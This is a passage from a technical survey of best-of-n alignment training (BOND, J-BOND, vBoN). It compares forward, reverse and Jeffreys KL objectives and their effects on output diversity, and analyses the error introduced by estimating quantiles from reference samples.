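The mixture can reach a forward KL as low as training on forward KL alone. If both runs fully minimized their own losses over the same prompts, the forward-only run would have the lowest forward KL the model can achieve, and the mixture could at best equal it. Any advantage for the mixture must therefore come from how training reaches the minimum, or from how well the trained model generalizes to new prompts.

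One possible reason is speed. If a small update changes each response's log-probability in proportion to its weight, forward KL falls in proportion to the average weight of a winner. For best-of-8 at the start of training, this average is 3.3 with forward weights and 6.1 with reverse weights. At the same learning rate, the reverse KL update would therefore reduce forward KL almost twice as fast as the forward KL update. An optimiser that rescales gradients, such as Adam, would shrink this difference.

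Noise could matter more near the end of training, when the supervised gradient is still noisy but the reverse KL gradient is not, provided the quantiles are accurate. The two expected gradients agree near the target, so the equal mixture has the same expected gradient as forward KL alone but half the noise from the best-of-n samples. The policy can then settle closer to the target at a given learning rate, though errors in the estimated quantiles would offset some of this benefit.

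Go and colleagues observed something similar when they trained GPT-2 to include a chosen word. Every other divergence they tried beat forward KL, even when they used forward KL to measure the result. Forward KL also did worse in a separate test where the policy had the same architecture as the target and could represent it, so limited capacity can't be the full explanation. They suspected the high variance of forward KL's weights. Larger batches reduced this variance, but forward KL still did worse, so variance may be only part of the reason.

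Their result only partly carries over to BOND. They couldn't sample from the target, so they estimated the forward KL gradient from the policy's own samples, weighting each by ρ. If the target requires a word that appears in one text in a thousand, ρ starts at 1,000 for texts that contain the word and 0 for the rest. Best-of-n training uses actual winners, each with a weight of 1. Even if it used importance weights, they couldn't exceed n at the start of training.

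A third possible reason for the mixture concerns finite data. *Jeffreys Flow* trains on an imperfect set of samples from a physical system and uses the system's known probability formula for the reverse term. With forward KL alone, the model can't surpass the quality of its samples. With the reverse term added, the model that minimizes the combined loss has a reverse KL from the true target no higher than that of the sample distribution. This is because reproducing the sample distribution exactly would bring the forward term to zero and leave only its reverse KL, so the minimum of the combined loss can't be higher than that.

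For language models, this guarantee is too weak to be useful. If a prompt has a single winner, the sample distribution puts all its probability on one text, and its reverse KL from the target is −log π_BoN of that text. For a 20-token summary this could easily be 30 nats, far more than the untrained reference's distance from the target. BOND can also generate fresh winners during training. Still, the reverse term provides information that a fixed set of winners lacks, because the reward model scores the policy's current outputs.

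The XSum curves don't distinguish between these explanations. Training with β = 0 at several learning rates would test the first, and averaging over many more winners per update would test the second. If a well-tuned forward-only run reached the same forward KL as the mixture, the mixture's advantage in the published curves would be that it trains more efficiently.

### Five values of β on Gemma 7B

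An appendix to the ICLR version adds a second comparison, on a larger model and a more typical task. Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma 7B on conversational prompts with β = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They used J-BOND, a version of BOND that uses less compute and trains towards the best of two samples from a slowly updated copy of the policy. The mixtures had a better trade-off between reward and KL from the reference than either direction of KL alone, and β = 0.5 had the best.

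This strengthens the case for mixing, because the finding no longer depends on one task or on a small T5 model. β = 0.5 also has a different effect here, because at n = 2 the spreads of the forward and reverse weights differ by a factor of only 1.7, if the quantiles are exact, compared with 5.6 at n = 16. An equal mixture worked in both settings, which suggests that the exact balance isn't critical.

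The XSum experiment measured how close the policy came to a fixed best-of-n distribution. The Gemma experiment measured the trade-off between reward and KL, and its target moved throughout training, so it doesn't show that β = 0.5 matches any particular distribution best. J-BOND also replaces the log-quantile with a crude reward based on two samples, which affects every run with β above 0, and the β = 1 run most of all. With accurate quantiles, reverse KL alone might do better.

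Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with vBoN, the reverse KL method of Amini and colleagues. They implemented vBoN on Gemma 7B with n between 4 and 512 and found that J-BOND had the better trade-off. They attribute this to both the moving target and the use of both KL directions, but this experiment also can't separate the two effects.

Their vBoN also used J-BOND's crude reward, which penalises a response only if it ranks below both comparison samples, because estimating quantiles accurately took too much computation in their setup. If those samples come from a fixed reference policy, a response at the 90th percentile has only a 1% chance of a penalty. The reward then gives little guidance for further improvement, which would hurt vBoN most at large n. The problem would have been smaller in the original vBoN, which used 200 reference responses per prompt.

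Sessa and colleagues also compared J-BOND at β = 0.5 with REINFORCE on the raw reward, at four regularisation strengths. J-BOND again had the better trade-off, and its best checkpoint scored higher on every benchmark they reported:

| Benchmark | REINFORCE on the raw reward | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.8 | 28.0 |
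| Big-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

The gains on GPQA and GSM8K are substantial. When Gemini compared each model's answers with those of three Mistral models, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, J-BOND led the baseline by only 0.01 to 0.03 points. J-BOND differs from the baseline in its reward, moving target and supervised term, so these results support the whole method more than the Jeffreys mixture itself.

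### Use in Google's Gemma models

In a paragraph that appears only in the preprint, Sessa and colleagues report that Google used J-BOND to fine-tune the released models Gemma 1.1 at 2 and 7 billion parameters, RecurrentGemma at 2 and 9 billion, and CodeGemma 1.1. Their own Gemma experiments used β = 0.5. The paragraph doesn't list a separate value for the released models, so they probably used 0.5 too, but this is unconfirmed. Sessa and colleagues also report that the 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 outperformed Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct in safety and instruction following, but they don't compare it to a version of Gemma 1.1 trained on another loss.

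Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning stage based on "improved versions of BOND" and of two weight-averaging methods, WARM and WARP. The report doesn't explain the improvements or give a value of β, so it isn't clear whether Gemma 3 kept the equal mixture. Training also included distillation from a larger teacher model, so the model's gains can't be credited to BOND.

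Gemma 3's rewards suggest one reason to modify the original method. Besides learned reward models, Google DeepMind used feedback from running code and correct answers to mathematics problems. When a reward is simply right or wrong, many responses tie, and BOND's quantile estimate counts ties as "no higher", so every right answer has a quantile of 1. On a problem that the reference model gets wrong 90% of the time, every wrong answer has a quantile of 0.9 and a log-quantile of −0.11. Right and wrong answers would therefore have almost the same reward on the hardest problems. Breaking ties at random widens the average gap to about 1.05 but adds some noise. The supervised term doesn't have this problem, because best-of-n still selects a right answer whenever there is one among the n candidates.

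## Effects on the diversity of outputs

A model trained towards the best-of-n distribution can lose variety in two ways. Best-of-n sampling discards low-ranked responses, so even a policy that matched the target perfectly would be less varied than the reference model. The policy can also fail to match the target and produce an even narrower range of responses. The choice of divergence affects only this second reduction in variety.

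### What best-of-n itself removes

In the continuous approximation, the relative probability of two responses a and b under the target is

π_BoN(a)/π_BoN(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · [u(a)/u(b)]^(n−1)

If the two responses have nearly the same rank, the second factor is close to 1 and best-of-n nearly preserves their proportions under the reference. The same holds for groups of responses. Suppose the reference recommends the coast in 90% of its holiday suggestions and the mountains in 10%, and the reward model gives both kinds the same average score and spread. Best-of-n then also recommends the mountains 10% of the time, for any n. If a trained policy recommends them only 1% of the time, the training caused the loss of diversity.

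By contrast, a slight but consistent preference in the reward model can make one feature dominate the outputs. Suppose a quarter of the reference model's responses use bullet points, and the reward model scores each of them slightly above every response without bullet points. The best of n responses then has bullet points unless all n candidates lack them, so the share with bullet points rises from 25% to 1 − 0.75^8, or about 90%, at n = 8 and 99% at n = 16. Because only rank matters, a preference of a hundredth of a point is enough. A model that matches the best-of-n distribution will reproduce this effect, whichever loss was used to train it.

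The drop in entropy roughly measures how much variety selection removes. If the selected responses are on average as likely under π_ref as ordinary responses are, the entropy falls by exactly the target's KL divergence from π_ref. At n = 8 this is 1.20 nats, equivalent to dividing the number of equally likely responses by 3.3. At n = 64 the divisor is 24. The assumption can fail when the reward model favours long responses, which may raise the entropy, or stock phrases, which will lower it further.

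A developer can measure the two losses of diversity separately by applying the same diversity measure to reference responses, best-of-n winners and policy responses for the same prompts. The drop from the reference responses to the winners is due to selection, and any further drop in the policy responses is due to the fit. Getting ten winners per prompt at n = 8 requires sampling 80 reference responses.

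### A policy that can only cut off the bottom

A deliberately limited policy shows how much the divergence can matter. Suppose the policy can only sample from the top share s of reference responses, in their reference proportions. With c = 1 − s as the cut-off quantile, its reverse KL from the target is

KL(π || π_BoN) = −log s − log n + (n−1) · [1 + c · log c/(1 − c)]

At n = 8, the policy is closest to the target when s ≈ 0.24, with a divergence of 0.26 nats. It then wins 88% of comparisons with the reference, almost as many as best-of-8, but is 1.43 nats from the reference, compared with 1.20 for best-of-8. It never produces a response from below the 76th percentile, although 11% of best-of-8 winners come from there. For larger n, the best value of s is close to 2/n, and is about 12% at n = 16.

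Forward KL is infinite for any cut, because the target gives some probability to the responses below it. The minimum is therefore at s = 1, where the policy is the reference and the forward KL is 1.20 nats. The Jeffreys mixture is also minimized at s = 1 for any β below 1, because any positive multiple of an infinite forward KL is still infinite. Under both losses, the policy here keeps all of the reference's variety but learns nothing from the reward model.

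Neural networks never face quite this choice. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token a positive probability, so forward KL stays finite. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) derives a lower bound that replaces the infinite penalty. If the target gives a set of responses total probability a and the policy gives it b, forward KL is at least

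a · log(a/b) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The best-of-n distribution gives responses below the 76th percentile a total probability of a = 0.111. If the policy gives them a probability b of one in a thousand, the forward KL is at least 0.42 nats. If b is one in a million, this bound rises to 1.19 nats. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of 1/b, so forward KL discourages omissions but does not rule them out.

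To see how this changes the example, keep the cut at the 76th percentile but let the policy give the responses below it any total probability, shared in their reference proportions. The best policy under each loss at n = 8 is then:

| | Probability below the 76th percentile | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 target | 11.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Forward KL | 11.1% | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
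| Equal mixture | 2.7% | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Reverse KL | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.88 |

Forward and reverse KL differ much less here than with exact zeros, and forward KL now yields a useful policy. Reverse KL still gives the lower-ranked responses only about a hundredth of their target probability. The mixing weight β now takes effect gradually instead of making no difference until it reaches 1.

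### Losing responses that are equally good

The responses the policy drops in that example rank fairly low, so many developers would be glad to lose them. A policy that drops responses as good as the ones it keeps is more worrying.

Suppose half of the target's responses are in one style and half in another, with equal rewards. The policy can match the target perfectly within the first style, but within the second its KL divergence from the target is always 2 nats in either direction. In both directions, the total KL divergence is the sum of a penalty for getting the styles' shares wrong and a weighted average of the divergences within each style. Forward KL uses the target's shares as the weights, so the second style adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 nat however often the policy uses it, and the policy still minimizes the total by using each style half the time.

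Reverse KL weights the errors by the policy's own shares, so the policy can reduce its loss by using the difficult style less. The share of that style that minimizes the loss is 12% under reverse KL and 28% under the equal mixture. The effect depends on the size of the error. If the policy's imitation of the difficult style were only 0.1 nats from the target, the best share under reverse KL would be 48%.

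In *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, Luong, Tran and Chen (2026) derive the same effect for single tokens. They split reverse KL into two errors, one in the main token's probability and one in how the student model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens. The second error has a weight of one minus the main token's probability. The student therefore becomes overconfident, because raising that probability lowers the loss when the other tokens are poorly matched, even if the probability is already correct.

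Stopping training early can also reduce variety under either KL direction. Suppose half of the reference's answers to a problem are correct, and the correct answers use two methods in a ratio of nine to one. With a pass-or-fail reward and random tie-breaking, best-of-4 makes 94% of the answers correct and keeps that ratio. If each kind of answer has its own adjustable score and training follows the gradient, both KL directions initially raise the common method's score nine times as fast as the rare one's. The rare method's share of correct answers falls from 10% to about 6% under forward KL and 5% under reverse KL before it recovers. If training stops at that point, the policy is less varied than its target, even though it has no limit on capacity.

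### Does reverse KL cause mode collapse?

The usual explanation for the loss of variety in reinforcement learning is that reverse KL is mode seeking. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) accepts this explanation. It notes that reinforcement learning on checkable problems often raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It argues that researchers have overlooked other f-divergences as a remedy because they have focused on reverse KL.

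GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the target of ordinary RLHF, π_ref · exp(r/λ), is often already concentrated. If λ is 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 for one response over another multiplies the ratio of their probabilities under the reference by about 22,000. If so, a policy that collapses may have matched its target.

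A policy can give every response a positive probability and still collapse, because some of those probabilities can be far too small to matter. Best-of-8, for example, gives the worst tenth of reference responses a total probability of one in 100 million. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) therefore only appears to contradict the result above when it concludes that the policy can't collapse. It correctly proves that the regularised optimum gives a positive probability to every response that has one under the reference.

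The best-of-n target is much less concentrated than the targets that GX-Chen and colleagues criticise. It makes no response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference, so best-of-8 can't put most of its probability on one long response that the reference rarely produces. If a policy trained on the log-quantile reward collapses to a few such responses, it has failed to match the target. Both KL directions reach their minimum when the policy matches the target, so the cause must be limited capacity, incomplete training or errors in the estimated quantiles.

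*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward pushes a model towards collapse, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure, so developers must tune the penalty carefully. Training towards best-of-n doesn't require tuning the penalty separately, because the choice of n fixes λ.

The second problem that GX-Chen and colleagues identify does apply to best-of-n. Training doesn't change the relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses, so a good answer that is rare under the reference stays rare compared with other good answers. Their remedy, MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), raises the reward of good responses that the reference seldom produces. If one of two equally good responses is nine times rarer under the reference, it needs a bonus of λ · log 9, or 0.31 at n = 8, to become as likely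 as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity without reducing quality. But with this bonus, the training target would no longer be the best-of-n distribution.

Replacing the reverse KL penalty in RLHF with a forward one doesn't guarantee variety. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the resulting gradient is not the gradient of forward KL to a fixed target. The policy that maximises the average reward minus λ · KL(π_ref || π) is proportional to π_ref(y)/(μ − r(y)), where μ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. As λ shrinks, μ approaches the highest reward and the policy concentrates on the best responses. Supervised training on best-of-n winners avoids this problem because it minimises forward KL to the target itself, KL(π_BoN || π).

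Experiments comparing forward and reverse KL penalties have had mixed results. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the entropy higher than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL did significantly better. Its penalty was for diverging from a rough proxy built from the current policy, which the policy had no reason to imitate closely. Neither experiment used the divergence to match a target, so they provide little evidence about the losses in BOND or vBoN.

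*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much variety training removes. It describes a small task with several correct answers, where the reward and penalty can be calculated exactly. Penalties based on entropy, forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon either reduced accuracy or moved the policy further from the reference's proportions among correct answers. Over five random seeds, CoKL, a penalty restricted to the correct answers, gave better accuracy and kept the policy closer to those proportions.

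If all correct answers earn the same reward, the exact optimum under a reverse KL penalty keeps them in the same proportions as in the reference model. Any change in those proportions in the reverse KL runs would then result from incomplete training. Best-of-n with a pass-or-fail reward and random tie-breaking also keeps these proportions, so a developer could check a policy trained with either direction of KL by comparing its proportions with the reference model's.

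### Comparisons from distillation

Researchers have compared forward and reverse KL far more often in distillation from a teacher model than in best-of-n training. Several of the distillation comparisons support the usual view that reverse KL reduces the variety of outputs.

Luong and colleagues found that students trained with reverse KL matched reference answers better than those trained with forward KL, but had a lower Distinct-2, the proportion of two-word sequences that are distinct (0.600 compared with 0.755). The reverse KL students were also more confident on average (0.91 compared with 0.75), and more confident than the teacher. But Self-BLEU, which measures how much generated texts overlap with each other, was almost the same for both. The results are therefore stronger evidence of overconfidence than of separate responses becoming more alike.

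Diversity-aware reverse KL gives a fixed weight to the error among tokens other than the main one, so a student can't reduce this part of the loss by becoming more confident in the main token. The method changes how the loss ranks imperfect students but not the target, since the loss is still zero only when the student matches the teacher.

Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, measured how often a model is uncertain about its next token. On competition mathematics problems, 18.5% of an 8-billion-parameter teacher's tokens had high entropy, compared with 6.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with reverse KL. Because the models also differ in size, this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the loss.

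They then added forward KL only at tokens where the teacher was uncertain. For students of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy over eight attempts by 1.16, 0.99 and 1.80 percentage points. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.37, 2.39 and 5.05 points. The larger gains in the share of problems solved suggest that the added variety was useful, especially for the largest student.

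The method did less well when another group tested it. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with plain reverse KL on instruction-following tasks, using three teacher–student pairs. The method did better for the GPT-2 pair but worse for the Llama and Qwen pairs, by 2.8 and 2.1 points of ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. ROUGE-L can penalise a good answer for being worded differently, so it is a poor test of a method meant to preserve variety. Li and colleagues were also using the method as a baseline for their own.

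*OPD Before RL* offers the clearest case in which forward KL gave both more variety and better results than reverse KL. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained students on scientific questions, with a teacher that could see the marking rubric. Both versions of the loss used the student's own responses. Forward KL gave higher entropy at every measured checkpoint and higher rubric scores at most of them. However, the comparison used a single seed, and some of the difference may come from the estimators, because forward KL was estimated from the teacher's 256 most likely tokens and reverse KL with an estimator called k3.

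Reverse KL performed best in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, where Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to assign tasks to other AI agents. The teacher was the same model with feedback on its earlier decisions added to its prompt. On GAIA2, a benchmark of tasks that change while the agents work, the success rate was 49.2% with reverse KL, 45.3% with Jensen–Shannon and 43.0% with forward KL.

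These percentages fit 63, 58 and 55 successes out of 128 tasks. A lead of eight tasks is about one standard error if the runs are independent, so chance could explain it. Each run also included a second loss that reinforced successful decisions, and Feng and colleagues suggest that reverse KL complemented it by penalising bad ones. They measured success, not variety, so a narrower policy could have been an advantage.

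The ranking can also depend on the temperature used in distillation. In *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, Luong and Chen (2026) divided the teacher's and student's scores by a temperature before comparing their probabilities. A temperature above 1 gives less likely tokens more weight in the loss. The table shows average ROUGE-L on three instruction-following benchmarks over five seeds, at temperature 1 and at a tuned temperature.

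| | GPT-2, temperature 1 | GPT-2, tuned | OPT, temperature 1 | OPT, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 19.70 | 25.53 | 25.00 | 29.08 |
| Reverse KL | 23.21 | 23.70 | 25.17 | 28.63 |
| Symmetric KL | 22.17 | 24.17 | 24.86 | 29.23 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 21.97 | 25.63 | 25.67 | 29.48 |

For GPT-2, forward KL trailed reverse KL by 3.5 points at temperature 1 and led by 1.8 after tuning. Luong and Chen explain that a higher temperature changes the probabilities the student learns under forward KL, but mostly rescales the gradient under reverse KL. Many earlier comparisons used temperature 1, so they may have underestimated forward KL. These results measure quality rather than variety, and the students didn't train on their own samples.

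Symmetric KL, which combines forward and reverse KL like the Jeffreys mixture, usually scored between the two or close to the better one. The table shows no general failure from mixing them, and in BOND's summarisation experiment the equal mixture kept both divergences low. Luong, Tran and Chen had argued that mixing fails because the reverse gradient can grow without limit and outweigh the forward one.

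### Why these results transfer only partly

Distillation differs from best-of-n matching mainly in that the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. If a student always begins with "Yes" but the teacher would begin with "It depends" 30% of the time, forward KL on those probabilities corrects the student immediately, even though the student never writes the alternative. A best-of-n winner contains only its own words, and nobody can calculate the target's exact token probabilities for real text.

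Forward KL for best-of-n is therefore closer to training on a teacher's written answers than to matching the teacher's probabilities. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods and found that the student trained on written answers had similar rubric scores but substantially lower entropy. Part of the reason may be that they generated the answers with a setting that excludes the teacher's least likely tokens. A looser setting and a higher sampling temperature raised the student's entropy, but not to the level of the student trained on probabilities. The high entropy of students distilled with forward KL is thus weak evidence that supervised training on best-of-n winners will preserve variety, particularly with one winner per prompt.

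"Forward KL" also refers to two different losses. Many distillation methods compute it token by token on text the student generates, while supervised training on winners computes it on text drawn from the target. Reverse KL doesn't have this ambiguity, because the token-level divergences on the student's own text add up to the divergence between whole responses.

Students in these studies are also usually much smaller than their teachers. A policy trained towards best-of-8 normally starts only 1.20 nats from its target, so it should imitate particular styles more easily than those students, and the difference between the KL directions should be smaller. This advantage shrinks as n grows.

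Temperature has no direct equivalent either. Raising the temperature when sampling the n candidates changes π_ref and therefore the best-of-n distribution.

One idea from distillation does apply here, because it needs only the probabilities of whole responses. Li and colleagues split reverse KL into a term for matching the teacher and a term for the student's entropy, then change their relative weights. Doing this for whole responses makes the optimum proportional to π_BoN(y)^α, or about π_ref(y)^α · u(y)^(α(n−1)). Giving entropy more weight makes α less than 1. At α = 0.9, a response that was nine times as likely as another of the same rank becomes only 7.2 times as likely. This adds variety that the best-of-n target lacks, but it also makes unlikely wording and mistakes more common, much as a higher sampling temperature does.

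## Estimation error and training stability

Reverse KL requires the quantile u of every response the policy generates, which developers can only estimate. The usual Monte Carlo estimate, û, is the fraction of k reference responses to the same prompt that score no higher than the policy's response. Forward KL avoids this problem because it requires only the best-of-n winners, but a fixed set of winners contains no information about the mistakes the policy makes during training.

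### Errors in the estimated quantile

Each reference response scores no higher than the policy's response with probability u, so the estimate û from k reference responses has a standard error of √(u(1−u)/k). The standard error of log û is about √((1−u)/(u·k)), and the reverse KL gradient multiplies it by n − 1.

Sessa and colleagues trained with k = 16. For a response at the median, the standard error of log û is then 0.25. Multiplying by n − 1 raises this to 1.75 nats at n = 8 and 3.75 nats at n = 16. At n = 8, moving from the median to the 60th percentile raises 7 · log u by only 1.28 nats, which is less than the standard error.

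Low-ranked responses are a bigger problem because their estimated quantile can be zero, which leaves its logarithm undefined. The estimate is zero when all 16 reference responses score higher, and for a response at u = 0.05 the chance of this is 0.95^16, or 44%. This happens often at the start of training, when the policy still equals π_ref. The policy's response and the 16 reference responses are then 17 draws from the same distribution, so the policy's response ranks last with probability 1/17. In a batch of 128 prompts, seven or eight responses would have no usable reward.

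Sessa and colleagues don't describe how they handled quantile estimates of zero. If their runs used the quantile without its logarithm, as one of their formulas implies, zeros would have caused no problem. The exact objective of Amini and colleagues stays finite when the estimate is zero, because one of its terms is π_ref(y)^n, but the resulting log-probability can be extreme. For example, if a review has a reference log-probability of −60 nats, n = 8 and the true quantile is 0.05, its log-probability under best-of-8 is about −79. If the estimated quantile is zero, the formula gives −480.

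High-ranked responses have a milder problem. When all k reference responses score lower, û is 1 and the reward can't rise further. With k = 16, this happens to 44% of responses at the 95th percentile. More than 99% of best-of-100 winners rank above that percentile, so 16 reference responses are far too few to train towards best-of-100.

The errors shrink if training succeeds, because the policy's responses move to high quantiles, where log û is more accurate. Under the best-of-n distribution, the average of (1−u)/u is 1/(n−1), so the typical error in (n−1) · log û is about √((n−1)/k), or 0.66 nats at n = 8 and k = 16. Keeping this error constant requires k to grow in proportion to n.

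With exact quantiles, the reverse KL gradient has no noise once the policy matches the target. Estimating the quantiles leaves each response with a random weight of about √((n−1)/k), compared with a weight of 1 for each winner in supervised training. Near the target, reverse KL is therefore less noisy than supervised training only if k is larger than about n − 1.

Errors in û largely average out over training if the developer draws new reference responses each time a prompt comes up. Stored responses repeat the same errors in every epoch, so the policy can learn them. Even with new responses, a small bias remains because the logarithm is concave, which makes the average of log û lower than log u. At the median with k = 16 and n = 8, this bias is about 0.2 nats after multiplication by n − 1.

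### Smoothing, learned quantiles and baselines

The simplest way to avoid quantile estimates of zero is to count the policy's response among the responses that score no higher than itself. If j of the k reference responses score no higher, the estimate becomes (j+1)/(k+1). With k = 16, the log-quantile can't fall below −2.83.

A less biased estimate uses the series log u = −[(1−u) + (1−u)²/2 + (1−u)³/3 + …]. Since (1−u)^m is the probability that m reference responses all score higher, k responses give unbiased estimates of the first k terms. These estimates add up to

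−[1/(j+1) + 1/(j+2) + … + 1/k]

With k = 16, the lowest possible estimate is −3.38. At the 5th percentile, the estimate averages −2.71, while the true log-quantile is −3.00. The remaining bias is negligible from about the 20th percentile up. Neither Sessa and colleagues nor Amini and colleagues reports using either correction. The smooth curve that Amini and colleagues fitted in their summarisation experiment also gives every score a finite log-quantile.

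All of these methods treat each prompt separately. In an appendix, Sessa and colleagues instead trained a second language model to predict the quantile u from the prompt and the response. They started it as a copy of π_ref and trained it as a classifier. For each policy response, they drew one reference response, and the model learned to predict whether the reference response scored no higher than the policy response. The best possible prediction is the probability of that event, which equals u.

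On the XSum summarisation task at n = 8, policies trained with the learned quantiles reached KL divergences and log-quantiles very similar to those of policies trained with Monte Carlo estimates. This is encouraging because the learned model needed one reference response per prompt at each step instead of 16. However, the developer has to train another model as large as the policy, and the policy might learn to produce responses whose quantile that model overestimates. Sessa and colleagues call their version naive and note that its predictions need not follow the order of the rewards.

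BOND reduces a different kind of noise by subtracting a baseline, the average return (log-quantile minus KL penalty) of the other generations in the batch. With raw rewards, an average over different prompts can be a poor baseline because some prompts have higher scores than others. Log-quantiles avoid this problem at the start of training, when their average is −1 on every prompt. Subtracting that average then reduces the mean squared reward from 2 to 1.

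The baseline matters even more near the target. If the policy matches best-of-n exactly, every response has the same return, −(log n)/(n−1). Without a baseline, each response at n = 8 would still contribute to the gradient with a weight of magnitude 2.08 after multiplication by n − 1, and these contributions would cancel only on average. Subtracting a baseline removes them but can't correct an error in an individual û.

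### How many reference samples are enough?

Amini and colleagues drew the reference responses before training. This sampling needs no gradients, runs easily in parallel, and has to be done only once, however many training runs follow. They also studied how many responses per prompt, M, the estimate requires.

They first plotted the estimates for three film-review openings, one negative, one neutral and one positive, with the number of samples M between 10 and 600. The curves barely changed after 200 samples, and 100 were enough for the negative opening.

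Next, for each of 5,000 prompts, they compared the reward distribution estimated from M samples with the one estimated from 600. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves and rejects the hypothesis that both sets of samples come from the same distribution if the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The last column below shows the calculated rate at which chance alone would produce a rejection at the usual 5% level if the M samples were part of the 600.

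| M | Prompts with a rejection | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.14% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 4.02% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 1.14% | 1.1% |
| 200 | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| 250 | 0 | 0.03% |

These results do not support the conclusion by Amini and colleagues that M = 250 gives a reliable estimate. Both sets of samples come from the same reference model, so the hypothesis being tested is true at every M, and the rejection rate measures only false alarms, not the accuracy of the estimate. With five samples, the test also has very little power, because it rejects only if the gap exceeds about 0.61. If the true quantile is 0.5 and all five samples score lower, the estimate is 1, and the test can still fail to reject.

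The drop in rejections as M grows doesn't show that accuracy improves either. If the M samples are part of the 600, the two sets overlap more as M grows, so they agree more often than the test assumes. The close match between the two columns suggests that the M samples were part of the 600.

The test is also poorly suited to this loss because it measures the difference between estimates, while the loss depends on their logarithms. At M = 250, it allows a gap of about 0.10, such as an estimate of 0.6 where the larger sample gives 0.5. At n = 100, that gap changes the reward by 18 nats. At the bottom of the ranking, an estimate of 0 instead of 0.05 would easily pass the test, even though the logarithm of 0 is undefined.

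A third experiment is more informative because it measures the trained policies. Amini and colleagues fixed n = 10 and trained with several values of M, using three random seeds for each. Reward and win rate generally rose with M, but M = 32 was competitive with larger values. Drawing those 32 samples for each prompt took ten minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

At n = 10 and M = 32, the typical error near the target is about 0.53 nats, so policies apparently tolerate errors of this size. The result doesn't extend to large n. At n = 512, the largest value used for vBoN, keeping the same error would take about 1,800 samples per prompt. The usual 200 samples would leave a typical error of 1.6 nats.

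### J-BOND's reward from two samples

J-BOND keeps n at 2, so the multiplier n − 1 is 1. For each prompt, it generates one response from the policy and two from the anchor, a slowly updated copy of the policy. That makes three responses per prompt, compared with 17 when a developer estimates the quantile from 16 new samples.

With two comparison samples, û can only be 0, ½ or 1. A median response scores below both samples 25% of the time, which makes û zero and log û negative infinity, so log û is unusable as a reward. J-BOND instead gives a response a fixed penalty if it scores below both samples and a reward of 0 otherwise.

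To set the penalty α, Sessa and colleagues required the average reward of a median response to equal its log-quantile. A response at quantile u loses to one anchor sample with probability 1 − u, and to both with probability (1 − u)². The condition at u = 0.5 is therefore

α · (1 − 0.5)² = log 0.5, so α = 4 · log 0.5 = −log 16 ≈ −2.77

The 16 in this formula has no connection with the 16 reference samples in the earlier experiments. At other quantiles, the average reward differs from log u:

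| Quantile u | log u | J-BOND's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.72 |
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.25 |
| 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.56 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.75 | −0.29 | −0.17 |
| 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.028 |
| 0.99 | −0.010 | −0.0003 |

The approximation is good in the middle of the range, and its lower limit prevents a single terrible response from dominating an update. At the top of the range, moving from the 90th to the 99th percentile raises the average reward by only 0.03, compared with 0.10 for log u.

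The crude reward hardly changes the target if the anchor stays fixed. With n = 2, the optimal policy is proportional to π_anchor · exp(−2.77 · (1−u)²). It beats the anchor in 67.6% of comparisons, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2, and its KL divergence from the anchor is 0.21 nats, compared with 0.19.

The main drawback is noise in the reward, which has a standard deviation of 1.20 nats for a median response. This is still less than the 1.75 nats of error from 16 samples at n = 8, because the multiplier is much smaller.

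One could also penalise a response that loses to only one of the two samples. The series estimate above, for example, gives −1.5 for two losses and −0.5 for one. Sessa and colleagues report no gains from assigning a reward to this intermediate case.

A policy trained towards best-of-2 of a fixed model would soon stop improving, so J-BOND uses a moving anchor. Three perfect rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-8, but they avoid multiplying quantile errors by 7, as training directly towards best-of-8 would. On XSum, Sessa and colleagues tested a simpler version that replaced the anchor with the current policy every 1,000 steps. The policy's reward kept rising, whereas runs with a fixed n of 4, 8 or 16 levelled off. The trade-off between log-quantile and KL from the reference was essentially the same as in the fixed-n runs.

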